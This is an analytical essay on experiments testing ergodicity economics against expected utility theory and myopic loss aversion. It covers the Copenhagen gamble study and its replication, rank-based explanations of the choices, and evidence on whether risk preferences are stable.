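They then made 312 choices a day. In 288 of them, each option was a pair of images, one bringing a gain and the other a loss, with equal chances. The participants did not learn the results while choosing. At the end of the day, a computer picked ten of their chosen gambles at random and applied the outcomes to their money. They could earn between nothing and 2,000 kroner a day, on top of a fixed 1,020 kroner for their time.

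The table gives two choices of this kind for someone with 1,000 kroner. The last column applies the limits of 0 and 2,000 kroner and assumes that she picks the same gamble every time, so all ten paid gambles are alike.

| Gamble | Average after one toss | Equally good sure sum under logarithmic utility | Average pay after ten tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, bolder: +428 or −321 | 1,054 | 985 | 1,297 |
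| Additive, safer: +107 or −107 | 1,000 | 994 | 1,000 |
| Multiplicative, bolder: ×2.239 or ×0.447 | 1,343 | 1,000 | 1,047 |
| Multiplicative, safer: ×1.496 or ×0.818 | 1,157 | 1,106 | 1,672 |

For a single toss, a person with linear utility picks the bolder gamble on both days, and one with logarithmic utility picks the safer gamble on both days. Ergodicity economics predicts the bolder gamble on the additive day and the safer one on the multiplicative day.

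Meder and colleagues fitted a power utility function to each day's choices. Its relative risk aversion, γ, is 0 when utility is linear and 1 when it is logarithmic. The most likely value was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. The average increase was 1.00, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.83 to 1.17, and γ rose for every participant. They also compared ergodicity economics with power utility that stays the same on both days and with a version of prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses separately. They estimated a 97.6 per cent probability that ergodicity economics described more of the participants than either rival did.

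A simpler test fit the theory less closely. On each day, linear and logarithmic utility recommended different gambles in 25 of the 312 choices. Participants took the logarithmic option 72 per cent of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted. On the additive day they took it 49 per cent of the time, although ergodicity economics predicts that they would mostly take the linear option. They clearly became more cautious when results compounded, but the evidence that they were close to risk neutral when results added comes from the fitted curve, not from these choices.

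They also based their caution on the money in the game rather than their total wealth, which was a mistake if they wanted their wealth to grow. For a woman with 50,000 kroner in the bank and logarithmic utility for everything she owns, one toss of the bolder multiplicative gamble is worth 1,335 kroner and one toss of the safer gamble only 1,156. Meder and colleagues say that the behaviour they observed was specific to the money in the game. Economists who have compared laboratory choices with participants' own finances have likewise found that most people don't combine the experiment's money with their own. Ergodicity economics does not explain why someone would treat 1,000 kroner from an experimenter as her entire wealth.

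### Could a fixed preference explain the change?

Doctor and colleagues' main criticism of an early version of the experiment was that Meder and colleagues had applied expected utility theory to each choice as if it were the only one. Participants received only the final payment, so the analysis should consider how each choice affected that payment. The published paper still evaluates one choice at a time, with wealth fixed at its level after the learning phase.

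The last column of the table suggests why the payment limit could matter. Suppose a participant wants only the highest average payment and knows that she can't take home more than 2,000 kroner. She should choose the bolder gamble on the additive day but the safer one on the multiplicative day, because any part of the bolder gamble's biggest wins above the limit is worth nothing to her. Her utility is a straight line on both days, yet she makes exactly the choices that ergodicity economics predicts. A payment rule can therefore produce the predicted switch without any concern for growth. The participants may not have known about the limit, though, since the instructions that Meder and colleagues print do not mention it.

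A fixed logarithmic utility function explains the results less well. Someone who always picked the additive gamble with the higher average would gain about 55 kroner per paid gamble, or about 500 kroner from nine of the ten. Since she starts with 1,000 kroner, she should treat the tenth gamble roughly as a person with 1,500 kroner would. If γ is calculated from her starting 1,000 kroner, it would appear to be about 0.67 instead of 1, though the risk in the other nine gambles would push it back up. The experiment's estimate was 0.15, well below what this utility function predicts.

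Meder and his co-authors replied differently in the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019), arguing that participants could not have worked backwards from their final payment. Participants didn't know how many gambles were coming, what they would be, how earlier ones had turned out, which would count, or how much money they currently had. Even planning two choices ahead would hardly change someone's behavior. Adam Goldstein, another critic, calculated that it would lower her apparent γ only from 1 to about 0.98.

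This reply holds only if people must trace the future's branches one by one to take account of it. But a worker who expects a salary has only a rough idea of what she will earn, and she still feels richer for it. Participants could similarly have expected their later choices to bring in some money. With a fixed logarithmic function, though, that expectation would not have made them bold enough, which is a better reason to doubt that they had one.

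Doctor and colleagues also argued that compounding is harder to judge. People tend to underestimate exponential growth and dislike bets with odds they can't work out, so they might become more cautious on the multiplicative day whatever their utility function. Meder and colleagues responded that their estimates were no less precise for that day, and that a partial replication found no strong evidence that people learned one set of images better than the other. But a participant can know what each image does and still be unsure what ten of them will do together, so these findings don't rule out the criticism. However, the criticism predicts only that people will be more cautious, not that γ will rise by about 1.

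Their last objection was that the version of prospect theory Meder and colleagues tested omits probability weighting. People may treat an even chance of the better outcome as if it were smaller. Suppose someone with linear utility gives that chance a weight just under 0.4. Of the additive gambles in the table, she will choose the safer one, so she will look risk averse even though her utility is linear. But she will still choose the bolder multiplicative gamble. The published paper also omits weighting, which makes its utility curves less trustworthy, but a constant weight would not explain why people became more cautious on the multiplicative day.

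### A larger replication

In July 2026, Skjold and colleagues, including Ole Peters, published a new experiment that answers some of these objections. They preregistered the design and analysis, and planned to test at least 50 participants and stop once the evidence reached a set strength. They recruited 68 people and analysed data from 58, after excluding eight who had not learned the images well enough and two who should not have been admitted.

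This time, the participants could see their wealth on the screen. They made 160 choices under each condition, with 2.2 seconds per choice, and each outcome changed their wealth immediately. Their pay was proportional to their final wealth and averaged 500 kroner, with a range of 0 to 5,000. They also received 500 kroner for taking part.

| | Copenhagen, 18 people | Replication, 58 people |
|---|---|---|
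| Choices per condition | 312 | 160 |
| Outcomes and current wealth | hidden | shown |
| Gambles that count | 10 at random | all |
| Most likely γ, additive | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Most likely γ, multiplicative | 1.15 | 1.06 |

The credible interval was −0.08 to 0.27 for the additive condition and 0.66 to 1.46 for the multiplicative one. These contain the values that ergodicity economics predicts, 0 and 1 respectively. Skjold and colleagues found no sign that differences in luck or in the variability of wealth explained the change. They also reanalysed the Copenhagen data and a pilot study, and in both, the model with those predicted values did much better than one in which each person's γ stays the same.

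They report that γ rose for all 58 people, by nearly six times the standard deviation of the individual changes. That ratio overstates how alike the participants were, because the method estimates each person's γ partly from everyone else's choices, which pulls unusual estimates towards the average. The group estimates are more informative, and they are impressive because Peters and his colleagues had specified the values 0 and 1 before anyone ran the experiment.

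The new design also makes a fixed utility function harder to dismiss. Lawson had pointed out that participants who knew the number of rounds and saw each outcome could in principle plan backwards from the end. In the new design, participants saw the outcomes, knew their current wealth, and knew that every choice counted.

Suppose a woman has logarithmic utility for the wealth she finishes with, starts the additive condition with 1,000 points and expects to gain about 50 points a round. With 160 rounds to go, she expects to finish with 9,000. She should treat the next gamble roughly as a person with 9,000 points would, so her γ, measured against her current 1,000 points, will appear to be about 0.11. In the multiplicative condition, with the same utility function, it will be 1. These are almost exactly the values that Skjold and colleagues found.

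But her caution should grow during the additive condition. Halfway through, she will have about 5,000 points and expect 4,000 more, so her apparent γ will be about 0.56, and by the last round it will be close to 1. Skjold and colleagues found the same difference between the conditions in both halves of the choices, which counts against this explanation. The test isn't conclusive, because they intervened when wealth became very high or low, which would have changed what a participant could expect to gain.

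### Adding up ranks

The spacing of the images allows a simpler explanation, without growth or a utility function. Participants in the Copenhagen experiment may have remembered only the order of the nine images, from 1 for the worst to 9 for the best, and chosen the gamble whose ranks had the higher total. The additive images were 107 kroner apart, and each multiplicative image multiplied wealth by a factor about 22 per cent larger than the one ranked below it.

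In the additive pair from the table, the bolder gamble combines images 9 and 2, for a total of 11, and the safer one combines 6 and 4, for a total of 10, so she picks the bolder gamble. In the multiplicative pair, the bolder gamble combines 9 and 1, for a total of 10, and the safer one combines 7 and 4, for a total of 11, so she picks the safer gamble. Because the steps are equal in kroner on one day and in logarithms on the other, adding ranks always leads to the same choice as maximising growth.

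A related theory in psychology, decision by sampling, holds that people judge an amount by its rank among others they have recently seen. Someone with two seconds to choose between four pictures could easily do this. Skjold and colleagues spaced their images less evenly, but the steps are still similar enough for ranks to be a good guide. They ruled out some other habits, such as repeating a choice that had just paid off. They also checked how well people had learned the images by asking which of two was better, but they note that participants could answer by knowing only the order.

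Showing people the numbers removes the need to remember images. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) did this in an experiment on time pressure with 81 people, who chose between 40 pairs of additive bets and 40 pairs of multiplicative ones. In all but a few pairs, which had an obvious answer, the two bets had the same average but one varied more. In the additive pairs both bets therefore gave the same growth, while in the multiplicative pairs the safer bet always gave faster growth. About half the respondents saw a clock counting upwards as they decided.

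The clock made no detectable difference to the additive choices. In the multiplicative pairs, respondents who saw the clock picked the safer bet significantly more often. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues conclude that people intuitively favour growth, and that respondents with more time moved towards choosing by the expected values they had learned about in their studies. Alternatively, people in a hurry may choose the safer bet when the arithmetic is difficult, as Doctor and colleagues would expect.

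The experiment is weak evidence in either case. The clock reduced the median time for the whole set of bets only from 694 to 579 seconds. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues thought risk was hard to compare across settings, so they compared the two groups within each setting and did not directly test whether the same people became more cautious when bets compounded. Only the six respondents who finished with the most money won a prize, which may have given cautious people a reason to gamble.

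### Losses that people notice

Samuelson's colleague refused a single bet but wanted to play it a hundred times. Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky found the same pattern in 1992 when they asked people about an imaginary bet with an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. About 43 per cent would play once and 63 per cent would play five times. When Redelmeier and Tversky listed the possible totals from five plays with their probabilities, 83 per cent accepted. A player loses money over five plays only by losing all five, a 1 in 32 chance, and many people apparently hadn't worked that out.

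The decision problem itself does not easily explain the difference between 63 and 83 per cent. Five plays and a list of their totals are the same lottery over final wealth, and nobody had real money at stake in either version. People who rank such lotteries correctly should give the same answer to both versions, whatever the shape of their utility function.

Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler called their explanation myopic loss aversion. It combines loss aversion with a habit of judging results over short periods instead of adding them all up. In 1995 they used it to explain why American shares had returned so much more than bonds. They calculated that an investor who weighed losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains would find shares and bonds about equally attractive if she judged her portfolio roughly once a year. If she judged it every twenty years, she would find shares much more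 attractive, because they rarely lose money over so long a period.

In 1999 they tested the idea on university employees choosing how to invest for retirement. Some saw a chart of one-year returns and put a median of about 40 per cent into shares. Others saw thirty-year returns calculated from the same data and put in about 90 per cent. All the employees were saving for retirement, so their horizons did not depend on which chart they saw. Lawson cites their paper for an alternative to Samuelson's diagnosis of his colleague.

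In 1997, Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters published an experiment with real money that many researchers have since copied. In each of nine rounds, a student received a small sum and could bet any part of it. The bet had a two-thirds chance of losing and otherwise won two and a half times the stake. Some students bet and saw the result every round, while others set one stake for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

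The bet gains about 17 cents on average for each dollar staked. A student who judges each round separately will reject it if she weighs losses more than 1.25 times as heavily as gains. If she judges three rounds together, she will lose money only if all three go wrong, which has a chance of 8 in 27. She will then reject the bet only if she weighs losses more than about 1.56 times as heavily as gains. A student whose weight is 1.4 will therefore bet if she sees combined results and refuse if she sees them one by one.

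The students who saw every result staked about 50 per cent of their money, and the others about 67 per cent. Both groups had the same possible bets and odds. The first group also bet every round, so they could adjust their stakes more often, which gave them little reason to be more cautious. Later researchers have disagreed about how much of the effect comes from seeing results less often and how much from committing to several bets at once.

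Professional experience does not seem to remove this effect. In 2005, Michael Haigh and John List ran a similar experiment with 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. Those who saw every result staked about 45 per cent, and those who saw combined results staked about 75 per cent, a larger gap than they found among students. In a later field experiment, Francis Larson, List and Robert Metcalfe varied how often professional traders received prices. The traders who received them less often invested about a third more in risky assets.

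The effect may be weaker for ordinary investors. John Beshears, James Choi and colleagues tested it in a more realistic setting than nine rounds with a lottery. They gave several hundred people money to invest in real funds for a year and found that less frequent reports did not lead them to hold more shares. Laboratory researchers have since found the effect with smaller returns, compounding and longer horizons, so it doesn't depend on every artificial feature of Gneezy and Potters's design. How much it affects people's savings is still uncertain.

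If people behave this way, the period over which they evaluate results is part of their psychology. Suppose two women put the same sum into the same fund for thirty years and cannot withdraw it. One reads every monthly statement and the other throws hers away. Both face the same probabilities of the same final sums. A theorist could add the dates of the statements to the decision problem, but that would not explain why the first woman judges each statement separately as a gain or a loss. This is some of the best support for Ford and Kay's claim that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty needs psychology.

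These experiments are also a problem for ergodicity economics. Gneezy and Potters's students received a fresh sum each round, so their results added up rather than compounding. Someone maximising growth should have staked everything in every round, regardless of when she saw the results, but the students kept back between a third and a half of their money. Expected utility of total wealth doesn't explain this either, because a smooth utility curve is almost straight over such small sums, so the students should still have staked nearly everything.

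### How stable is risk preference?

Neither circumstances nor fixed tastes fully explain people's caution. People who face the same problem do not always choose alike, and a person who is cautious in one task is not always cautious in another.

In a study published in 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questionnaires about attitudes or habits, such as smoking and gambling. Others were tasks in which people chose between lotteries or decided when to stop pumping up a balloon that might burst. The questionnaires agreed fairly well with one another, and answers were quite stable when 109 of the participants returned six months later. The tasks agreed poorly with one another and with the questionnaires, and scores on them changed more over time.

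An economist who measures a person's utility function from one set of lotteries may therefore learn little about how that person will behave elsewhere. People may still have lasting attitudes to risk. Frey and colleagues found that the questionnaires shared a general factor, which was about as stable as a personality trait. But in questionnaires people report how they usually behave, which may reflect a steady job or a large family as much as a taste for danger.

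Skjold and colleagues found in one experiment that both circumstances and individual differences affected how cautious people were. The whole group's caution shifted depending on whether results added or compounded, but the people who were more cautious in one case also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. Two standard risk questionnaires did not help predict anyone's γ, which fits the weak link between questionnaires and tasks that Frey and colleagues had found.

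Doctor and colleagues say that thousands of studies find differences between individuals, and cite one by Olivier l'Haridon and Ferdinand Vieider of 2,939 people in 30 countries. Some of these differences may come from differences in wealth or prospects that the experimenters did not measure. But under ergodicity economics, everyone in a laboratory game with stated rules and a common starting sum has the same function, so any lasting differences must be mistakes.

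An average stake close to the predicted value can hide large variation. In an experiment by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey, people could bet repeatedly on a coin that they knew had a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. The Kelly stake is 20 per cent of one's money. Skjold and colleagues report that the average stake was about 15 per cent, but that stakes varied greatly between people and from bet to bet. More than a quarter of the players went broke, which cannot happen to anyone who stakes a fifth of their money each time.

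The average is also poor evidence that the players wanted growth, because logarithmic utility leads to the same choices when bets compound (Collins, *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*).

### Which results separate the theories

Three theories make different predictions about these experiments.

| Result | Ergodicity economics | Fixed utility of final wealth | Myopic loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
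| More caution when results compound | predicts it, with γ rising from 0 to 1 | allows it, for some utility functions and payment rules | does not predict it |
| More risk-taking when results come less often | does not predict it | does not predict it | predicts it |
| Lasting differences between people in the same game | does not predict them | allows them | allows them |
| Ignoring money outside the game | does not predict it | does not predict it | predicts it |

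The results in the first row are the best evidence for ergodicity economics, because none of its rivals predicted the size of the change. They also show the theory's clearest advantage over the simple model in which each person applies the same γ to every choice. Skjold and colleagues acknowledge that this model is only one version of expected utility theory. A person with a fixed utility function for her final payment could behave quite differently. The other rows favour theories that include more psychology.

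*Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) proposes an experiment in which a single number sets the wealth process, from 0 for additive to 1 for multiplicative, and participants know the average return and its volatility. When that number is one half, ergodicity economics predicts square-root utility (γ = 0.5). Such a bet is unfamiliar to almost everyone, so participants would be less likely to get the right answer from a rule they had learned elsewhere. The design depends on the growth maximiser eventually becoming the richest player, and the paper examines whether that would happen within a reasonable time.

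An experimenter could test the ranking explanation more easily by spacing the additive images unevenly. Suppose the nine images, ranked 1 to 9, are worth −400, −200, −100, −50, 0, 50, 100, 200 and 400 kroner. A gamble between +400 and −200 gains 100 kroner on average, and its ranks add up to 11. A gamble between +200 and −50 gains 75 kroner on average, but its ranks add up to 12. A participant who wants her money to grow should choose the first gamble, while one who adds ranks will choose the second.
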